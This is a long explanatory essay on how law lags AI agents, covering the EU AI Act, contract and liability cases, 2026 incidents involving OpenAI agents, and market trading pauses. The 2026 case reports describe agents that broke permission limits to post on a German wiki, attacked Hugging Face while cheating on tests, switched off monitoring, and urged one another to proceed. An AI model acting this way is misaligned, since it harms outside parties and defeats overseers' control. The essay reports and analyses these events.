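The Act took 38 months to go from proposal to adoption, close to OSHA's average of 39 months from proposal to final rule. Its high-risk duties will begin 79 months after the proposal for some systems and 87 months after it for others. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in under eight months, so European institutions can evidently act quickly, at least to pass a postponement that many companies want.

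The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give the official reasons for the postponement. The technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The European Commission had also fallen behind with its own guidance. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk had been due on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. The Commission eventually published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation.

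Politics also played some part. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen denied that the EU was backing down. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought a delay was inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the old date. Both accounts may be right, since missing standards would have made some delay necessary even without lobbying. But nobody can tell from the dates alone how much of the extra 16 months for recruitment and credit systems came from slow procedure and how much from opposition. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU used the Omnibus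 to delay the rules when it should have fixed the Act's excessive demands.

Even so, parts of the Act already apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the bans have applied since early 2025 and that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. In the same eight months, legislators also used the Omnibus to respond to a newer abuse by banning systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

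The European Commission drafted the AI Act 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and the Act has no category for AI agents. In an answer on its help site, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission argues that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include them. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, so that a company can't escape its duties by dividing the work among several programs.

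The law covers agents mainly because the legislators wrote broad definitions, and they did not foresee much of what agents would do. The high-risk duties depend largely on what people use a system for, and buying cardboard boxes is not a listed high-risk use. If the retailer's purchasing agent writes to a supplier's sales staff, the staff may have to be told that they are dealing with AI. These duties would not settle whether the agent may order from 400 suppliers and cancel 399 of the orders. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

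### Electronic agents in 1999

American contract law provided for automated dealing much earlier. In 1999 the commissioners who draft model laws for the US states approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has since adopted. Some lawyers doubted that two computer programs could make a contract when no person had looked at the deal, because a contract traditionally requires two parties who intend to agree. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review, and provides that such programs can bind the parties using them even if no individual knew of the terms.

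The drafters had in mind simple programs that follow fixed instructions. But in their official comments, they recognised that AI might one day allow programs to learn from experience and write their own new instructions, and suggested that courts could then read the definition accordingly. This is a rare case of negative lag, in which the rule was in place long before the conduct became common. It was possible because the drafters addressed a narrow question and left most of contract law alone.

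The statute also shows how little an early law may settle. Under it, the retailer in the box trade probably has 400 valid contracts. Whether the retailer may cancel 399 of them depends on the terms and on the general law of good faith, to which the statute refers such questions. The statute is also unclear about what happens when a program does something its user never wanted. The E-SIGN Act, a federal law of 2000, protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person who would be bound, and it leaves other law to determine when that is the case.

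### Three disputes about automated decisions

Singapore's highest court faced a version of that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through software. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off its normal price feed, and B2C2's program sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market rate. The program had used an extreme fallback price that its programmer had set for when market data was too sparse. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

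The judges had to decide whether B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake, because that knowledge could have made the contracts void. Programs don't know things in the sense the law requires, so the judges had to choose a person whose knowledge counted. The majority chose the programmer, who had not written the fallback price to exploit anyone's error. They therefore held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices, and he believed such a trader would obviously have recognized a mistake.

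The ruling came 34 months after the trades. It covers deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It does not decide whose knowledge counts when a program's behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer's choices.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) was a much smaller dispute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

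Moffatt's case took 15 months, less than half as long as *Quoine*. But the tribunal handles small claims online, and its decisions do not bind courts. The chatbot also only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the ticket himself, so the tribunal did not have to consider what happens when software commits someone to a deal.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. American employment statutes bind employers and their agents, meaning people or firms that act on an employer's behalf, so the court in *Mobley v Workday* had to decide whether a software supplier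 could be such an agent.

In July 2024 the judge in Mobley v. Workday ruled that Workday could be liable for discrimination if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She saw no reason to treat a decision differently because software had made it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but left claims that the software had an unjustified effect on protected groups, which require no proof of intent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. At that point, 27 months after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

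### Does existing law already cover agents?

People who say that existing law already covers AI agents may mean that courts can always find a person or firm to hold responsible. They may also mean that the law already determines which acts are allowed, which is a much stronger claim. Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, takes a middle position, listing open questions in contract, tort and criminal law but denying that lawyers have no existing law to work from.

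The record on responsibility is fairly encouraging. None of these disputes required a court to treat software as a legal person, and Air Canada's attempt to avoid responsibility for its chatbot failed. The simplest general rule is to attribute an agent's acts to the firm that deploys it. The firm chose to use the agent, profits from it and can limit what it does, and an injured outsider can usually identify the firm. Artzt and deVadoss similarly propose, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, that legal duties should follow from an organisation's decision to let an agent act without prior human review.

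Several scholars discussed in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also see no need to replace existing law. Maarten Herbosch argues that tort law needs targeted refinements, such as treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect. He also argues that doctors' liability already raises similar problems of proving what caused an injury. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think computer scientists can address many of the legal concerns by building agents that explain their plans before acting.

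Attribution works less well where liability depends on what somebody knew or intended, as it does for fraud, many crimes and the claim of mistake in *Quoine*. AI agents make this difficult because developers cannot fully specify a model's goals, so even they cannot be sure what it is pursuing, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents*. If a court considered only what the programmer had in mind, a firm might face less liability for an agent that nobody understood than for a program whose every instruction somebody had written. Mance's test would avoid that result. So would greater use of rules that do not require intent, like the one that allowed Mobley's claims to proceed, but legislators would hesitate to remove the intent requirement from serious crimes.

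Negligence raises a different difficulty, because a defendant is normally liable only for harm that a careful person would have foreseen. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. When a user later complained about a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. Few people would have predicted that result, but courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Firms will also find it harder to claim surprise as they gain experience with agents. Injured people may struggle more with proof than with foreseeability. Kolt and his colleagues examined the public documentation of 67 agents and found that fewer than 10 per cent of the developers reported an external safety evaluation.

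Chains of agents are harder still, such as when one agent rates suppliers, a second plans the purchases and a third places the orders, each agent coming from a different company. Artzt and deVadoss warn that later agents may take an early error as fact and act on it before anyone has reviewed the whole chain. The law professor Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review also describes, adds that developers can influence an agent without its user knowing, such as by steering purchases towards shops that pay the developers a share. She calls these developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law does not account for them.

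A supplier could sue the retailer, which would then have to recover the money from the other companies. That fails if the retailer is bankrupt or if its contracts with those companies exclude their liability. The supplier might then try to sue the developer directly, but it has no contract with the developer and has lost only money. In many American states it would face the economic loss rule, which courts still disagreed about after 35 years.

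The larger claim, that the law already determines what agents may do, has much weaker support. A judge who knows that the retailer is responsible for its agent's 400 orders still has to decide whether placing them was wrong. Some rules rest on assumptions about human conduct that no longer hold. Christoph Busch points out that European consumer law relies on sellers disclosing information to buyers, which does little good if the buyer's software makes the choice. Legislators have started to propose rules for agents. In 2026 US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require consumer agents to act within limits that users set and can withdraw, and to keep records of what they do.

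The reported cases probably make existing law look more adequate than it is. Moffatt knew which company had misled him and how much money he had lost, and B2C2 had about 3,000 bitcoin at stake. Their disputes were easy to notice and worth pursuing. A dispute over one cancelled box order is neither, and would probably end in an unreported settlement.

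## Case reports from 2026: what AI agents did and how institutions responded

In 2026, AI agents did several things that hardly anyone noticed for weeks. Official records usually miss the early stages of the lag, because courts hear only disputes that somebody has noticed, but in these cases later investigations were able to date them. The best-documented cases involve agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training or testing. Some filled a nearly dormant German wiki with messages to one another, and others broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

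### A wiki with one administrator

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. It had received 20 edits in the previous decade when AI agents began posting there on 24 May 2026. The agents were working on timed fact-finding exercises and had permission to read the internet but not to write to it. At first they posted useful links. From 16 June they exchanged answers on a large scale, because many faced questions that others had already answered. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki by the researchers who found the posts, reports about 17,000 edits by agents, including some 13,000 within a week, or one every 47 seconds.

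The site's administrator took the pages for spam and started deleting them. For five days, the administrator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents kept creating about 400 a day, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links, and the administrator restored it nine times.

At those rates, the number of unwanted pages grew by 300 a day. It rose by about 1,500 in five days, and the administrator would have needed another 15 days to clear those even if the agents had stopped. Keeping up with 400 new pages a day would have taken four people deleting 100 each. A cap of 100 new pages a day would have let one person keep up, but administrators don't think to set a cap on a site that gets two edits a year.

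The posting stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. On 21 June, visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI had begun reading the agents' pages, and the researchers infer that staff saw the messages and intervened. If so, the company running the agents ended the posting in about a day, after the administrator, who had every right to remove the pages, had only been able to slow their growth.

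### Attribution and OpenAI's response

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They and two colleagues published their findings on 4 September. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a name. The server logs were better evidence. Almost all the edits (98.5 per cent) came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, and ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages usually opened the same page within minutes of an edit.

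Azure has many other customers, and some run OpenAI's models. To rule out an outside customer, collusion.wiki cites the cost of running agents under more than 3,700 names for six weeks. Some agents also tried to tamper with the site in ways that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked. The visits from OpenAI's own addresses, followed by the sudden stop, best fit an internal experiment.

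OpenAI first said it could not comment on a report it had not seen. Two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that company officials learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. In the Reuters story, which NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* reprints, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident.

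A day later OpenAI changed its position. It acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported, and promised a framework within weeks for reporting such behaviour. It classed the posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, and said the industry had no clear standard for disclosing it. The company's response settled whose agents they were, but it is still disputed what the company knew and when.

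The point about standards is partly right. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting an incident after a company becomes aware of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists the deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dormant wiki full of messages doesn't clearly fit either category. Reports under the code also go to officials, so the public might not have heard about the incident even if the code had applied.

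On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), no American law required OpenAI to tell anyone. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament called on the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves. The public learned of the wiki 103 days after the first post and 74 days after the agents abruptly stopped.

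### The Hugging Face breach

The July case did more damage. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but about 700 of them gained it anyway and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, taking login credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test.

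| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal server | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | 3 |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents | 6 |
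| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | 8 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 36 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 44 |
| 29 or 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 78 or 79 |
| 30 September | An official confirms a federal probe | 79 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own monitoring detected it. OpenAI had earlier chances to act. One of its teams saw the unauthorised messages about six weeks before the attack. When the agents overloaded the internal server in early July, security staff repaired it and the company resumed the tests, because the people handling the outage did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered. Noticing, the first stage of the lag, failed here within a single company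 that had logs of its agents' actions, so an outside regulator with less information would have had little hope of doing better.

After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its largest training runs. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. A pause slows risky conduct and needs no new law, so a developer can impose one long before a court or legislature acts, but the developer also decides when it ends. OpenAI began releasing a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in the first week of September, about four weeks before the federal probe became public and more than ten weeks before California sued. Its own researchers had warned that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

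The reports of 26 August were unusually detailed for an AI company's account of its own failure. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, nonprofits that study the risks of AI systems, also examined the incident and published separately. But OpenAI set the terms of their review. Nolan found that the review covered roughly the week of the breach, gave the reviewers only a few days at OpenAI's offices, and left out a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that groups such as METR depend on a laboratory's goodwill for future access. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had reportedly restricted independent auditing.

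The government responded slowly compared with the attack, but quickly compared with most of the legal record. California filed its suit 126 days after the attack ended, about 50 times as long as the attack had lasted. Mobley's case against Workday was still undecided after 27 months, but most of that time came after filing, and California's suit was only entering that stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, was still investigating the industry when an official confirmed the probe to Reuters. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, called the probe the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were also seeking information.

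### Wikimedia and the later discoveries

Within days of the DseWiki report, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18 more sites that the agents used between May and July, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. OpenAI later disclosed unexpected contact between its agents and websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and published the results on 5 October. It found edits, traffic and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, all of which it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that general readers could not see the edited pages and that the foundation found no sign of compromised data. The traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May.

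The harm was therefore small, and the case is mainly useful as evidence about detection. Wikipedia already requires people who run automated editing programs to get approval first, so the foundation did not need a new rule to object to the edits. Although it has experienced staff and detailed logs, the foundation took about five months to connect the May outage with OpenAI's agents, and it looked for them only after other sites had reported the same problem.

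By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was searching its own records, about 50 petabytes of data from training and testing. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) put the cost of this review, which could take months, at more than $500,000 a day. Few of the affected organisations could afford a similar search, so OpenAI is best able to find the breaches even though it may be held responsible for them.

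That makes the totals hard to interpret. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that is the company's own figure, and it measures something different from the number of sites visited or organisations notified. A developer that searches thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct. The list may also be incomplete. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

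The conclusions are also limited because most of the evidence concerns models in training or tests, and in July OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Nobody has published the number of test runs in which agents stayed within bounds, so a rate cannot be calculated from the 80 cases. A finished purchasing agent sold to a retailer might break out far less often, or it might do so where no laboratory keeps the logs.

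### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

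One of the state's two claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents into other people's systems without authorisation. The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct affecting a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the argument that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online.

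Both claims use general standards that predate AI agents. Bonta compared the company's models to a car or a toy, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards if it can hurt people. This supports the argument that existing law can cover new conduct without a special statute. The state can also avoid the question of what an agent or its programmer intended. It alleges that OpenAI chose to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That allegation does not require anyone at the company to have wanted an attack.

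Because the standards are general, the court would have to decide how secure a test environment must be and how closely a developer must watch it, with no settled practice to measure OpenAI against. The penalty is also uncertain, because it depends on what the court counts as a violation. California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court orders and the surrender of any profits from the conduct. If the court counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, less than half a day's spending on OpenAI's review, but the maximum would be $2.5 billion if it counted a million people who had relied on a misleading statement.

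OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the attorney general's office. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems broke into places they should not have, which confirms part of his reply. The reply is a weak legal defence, because similar problems at other companies don't excuse OpenAI, but it is a stronger argument about remedies. If every large developer has the same problem, a rule for all of them would do more than a judgment against one.

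The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up, but the company has not had to answer these accusations in court. No judge has ruled on any part of the case. A settlement would set no precedent, though it might change how OpenAI tests its models. If the parties litigate to a final ruling and the courts take as long as Singapore's did in *Quoine*, a case about cryptocurrency trades, that ruling will come in about May 2029.

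### Moltbook, a network for agents

The agents in these cases collaborated on sites that other people owned. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, gave agents their own social network, where they could post and comment while people watched. Screenshots of agents founding a religion and complaining about humans soon spread. If norms among agents form spontaneously and at machine speed, Moltbook would seem a good place to find them.

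Many of the most striking posts on Moltbook probably came from people. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for human involvement by checking the timing of posts, since many agents posted on a regular schedule that a human prompt would disrupt. Li traced six widely shared episodes and could not attribute any to a clearly autonomous account. Irregular timing is indirect evidence, because a software fault could also disrupt the schedule, and some accounts had posted too little to classify. But the evidence is enough to rule out treating the famous posts as customs that the agents developed among themselves.

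The remaining activity contained few signs of stable norms. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou found that agents on the site hardly adjusted to one another and that no account kept its influence for long. They attribute this to the lack of a shared memory. A group can't uphold a norm if its members don't remember what they have penalised before.

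Manik and Wang offer some evidence on the other side in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026). Posts that told other agents to do something were more likely than other posts to attract replies warning about the risks. A warning is a start, but unlike a boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model, it requires almost no sacrifice from the agent that posts it and penalizes the agent that receives it even less. The replies may also repeat cautions that the models learned in training, in which case the norm existed before the agents joined Moltbook.

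### Which rules were missing

Most of the harmful conduct in these cases broke an existing rule. The gaps appear mainly in the rules about what people had to do before and after the agents acted.

| Case | Known rule | Question without a settled rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on DseWiki | The administrator may remove spam, and OpenAI had barred its agents from writing to the internet | None that would have stopped the posts | Speed |
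| Silence about DseWiki | European deadlines for security breaches and serious harm | Whether a developer must disclose misbehaviour that causes neither | Novelty |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Laws against breaking into computers | None that would have stopped the attack | Speed |
| Testing before the attack | General duties not to endanger or mislead the public | How secure a test must be and who investigates a failure | Novelty |
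| Edits to Wikimedia's wikis | Automated editors need approval | Little, since the approval rule covers it | Speed |
| Conduct on Moltbook | Whatever the site's operators enforce | Which behaviour agents should penalise among themselves | Novelty |

A clearer norm against hacking would not have protected Hugging Face. In extracts that OpenAI published from its agents' written reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. When another agent hesitated over a similar doubt, a peer posted a message telling it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model's behaviour, but these extracts suggest that the agents had some information about the rule. They resemble the AI henchmen that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about more than agents that looked for a norm and found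 none.

Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that the training then reinforced it, even though the company's instructions prohibited such conduct. Hadfield's normative competence would be of little use in such a system, because an agent that accurately predicted how training would respond to its behavior would have learned to cheat.

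The agents developed some expectations of one another. Several held off when one asked the group to wait, although others ignored similar requests. These habits took days to form, much faster than trade customs do, but they served the agents' tasks at the expense of outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in forming the expectation that agents should wait for the signal to attack it. Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to let agents settle their own norms.

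People lacked settled expectations about testing and disclosure. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events, and he wants legislators to expand them. The gap may have been narrower than OpenAI suggested, since any company whose machines had flooded a stranger's website could have worked out that it should tell the owner, even without an industry standard. But relying on a general sense of decency leaves companies with no deadline, no designated office to notify, and no penalty for staying silent.

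Governments have begun to respond with new rules as well as investigations. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. On 29 September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has made enquiries and called for evidence on agents, a sensible first step where the facts are still unclear.

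These reports include almost no cases like mass ordering, where an agent does something harmful that no rule covers. The 2026 cases came to light because a security alert went off, a server failed or a researcher searched for agents posting where they shouldn't. A retailer's purchasing agent that placed mass orders would not be discovered in any of these ways. The shortage of such cases may mean that they are rare, or that they are common and nobody is checking for them.

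OpenAI's reporting framework is the closest thing in these cases to a new norm. The company promised it on 5 September, and by 16 November Pusateri was listing it among the steps OpenAI had taken, so drafting took no more than 72 days. An agency or a court would usually take much longer. However, OpenAI wrote the framework that is supposed to bind it. The framework will become an industry norm only if other developers come to expect the same reports from one another, and if a company that hides the next incident faces some consequence for doing so.

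## Field experience with fast software: stock markets, Wikipedia bots and web crawlers

Stock exchanges, Wikipedia and website owners had to deal with software faster than its supervisors long before anyone built a purchasing agent. None of them learned to write good rules as fast as the software acted. Exchanges and Wikipedia mostly slowed the software down or let it in gradually, so that people could judge what it was doing. Website owners could only ask the operators of web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, to stay out, and many operators now ignore the request.

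### The flash crash and the trading pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The fall wiped out $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010). Traders had been nervous all day about economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart* (2010) by Bart Chilton, then a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. In mid-afternoon, one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion.

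The firm had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

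An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover, and a few sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the shares' prices just beforehand.

Within about two weeks, exchanges proposed pausing trading in any share whose price moved by 10 per cent or more in five minutes. The SEC (2010) approved the rule on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. The SEC told investors that each pause would last five minutes and apply on every American market. The exchange that called the pause could extend it if buy and sell orders were still far out of balance, but other exchanges were free to resume after ten minutes. On 6 May, the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in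 some shares under its own rules, and orders had gone to other exchanges that carried on trading.

The SEC approved the rule 16 weeks before the regulators' staff finished explaining the crash. Even then, the futures exchange disputed the importance of the selling program, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader working from his home in London with manipulating the same market on the day of the crash. But a pause doesn't depend on knowing what caused the crash. The SEC said its purpose was to give the market time to attract new buyers and sellers and find a reasonable price. The SEC also limited the risk of a mistake by approving the rule only as a trial until December, at first for shares in the S&P 500.

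The trial was flawed because it paused trading in response to trades that had already taken place, so a single mistaken trade could stop a healthy market, as Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* notes. Within days, erroneous trades in Washington Post shares caused the first pause.

Exchanges filed a plan for a better system on 5 April 2011, according to the SEC. The regulator approved it on 31 May 2012 and scheduled it for the following February (Nazareth, 2012, *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*), but it didn't begin until April 2013. The system prevents trades outside a price band that moves with the market. If shares in a large company have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42, which is 5 per cent either way. If trading can't take place within the band for 15 seconds, a five-minute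 pause begins. The band is 10 per cent for less heavily traded shares, and both bands were twice as wide near the opening and close of the market.

The rough, temporary remedy took five weeks, and its replacement took 35 months. Exchanges could take longer over the replacement because the temporary remedy was already in force.

### What pausing costs

Trading pauses have not calmed markets as their designers hoped. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, 2019) used Nasdaq order records to separate the effects of a pause from those of the price move that caused it. Pauses broke price trends and helped traders find a new price. But afterwards volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. Traders also changed their behaviour in anticipation of a pause.

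In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused the whole stock market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed it for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The market closed early on the rule's first day. Three days later it closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator withdrew the rule that night. Many economists think investors rushed to sell before the next limit locked them in. Share prices were falling for other reasons too, so it is hard to tell how much of the panic the rule caused.

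Pauses can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds held shares that had themselves stopped trading, so nobody could work out what the funds were worth. In response, exchanges changed how trading resumes. According to a commentary in Markets Media, this should reduce repeated pauses in the same share.

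A price limit also does nothing about harm that doesn't show up in prices. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that bought and sold shares for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Since 2011 the SEC had required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, which made Knight responsible for checking its own program's orders. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate checks.

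### A ban on orders placed to be cancelled

Some traders in futures markets placed large orders they meant to cancel, hoping to make others believe prices were about to move. In July 2010 the US Congress banned this practice, known as spoofing, which it defined as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. Prosecutors first won a conviction in November 2015, against Michael Coscia, whose program had placed and withdrawn orders within a fraction of a second. He argued that the statute was too vague to follow, but an appeal court rejected this in 2017, seven years after Congress had acted.

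The ban would not clearly cover a retailer that orders boxes from 400 suppliers and cancels 399 of the orders, because the retailer does want one of them and isn't trying to mislead anybody about prices. Many respectable traders also cancel most of their orders when prices change. European law has its own ban on manipulation, but it also requires exchanges to be able to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to completed trades. This method is cruder, but nobody has to prove intent in court to apply it. A marketplace for boxes could set a similar limit, and 399 cancellations for one purchase would exceed almost any limit it chose. The marketplace would still have to decide how many cancellations an honest buyer needs.

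### How Wikipedia admits a bot

In 2002 a bot called Rambot used census data to create about 30,000 articles on American towns in the English Wikipedia, which was still small. Some editors welcomed the articles and others thought they swamped everything else. The argument led to a policy requiring bots to have permission.

On the English Wikipedia, a bot's operator must first file a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will run and whether someone will supervise it. Other editors can ask questions or object, and the operator is expected to show that the community wants the task done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a small body of experienced volunteers, may then allow a short trial, often of a few dozen edits. The operator reports the results, and anyone can inspect each edit. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot only for that task, and a new task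 usually needs another request.

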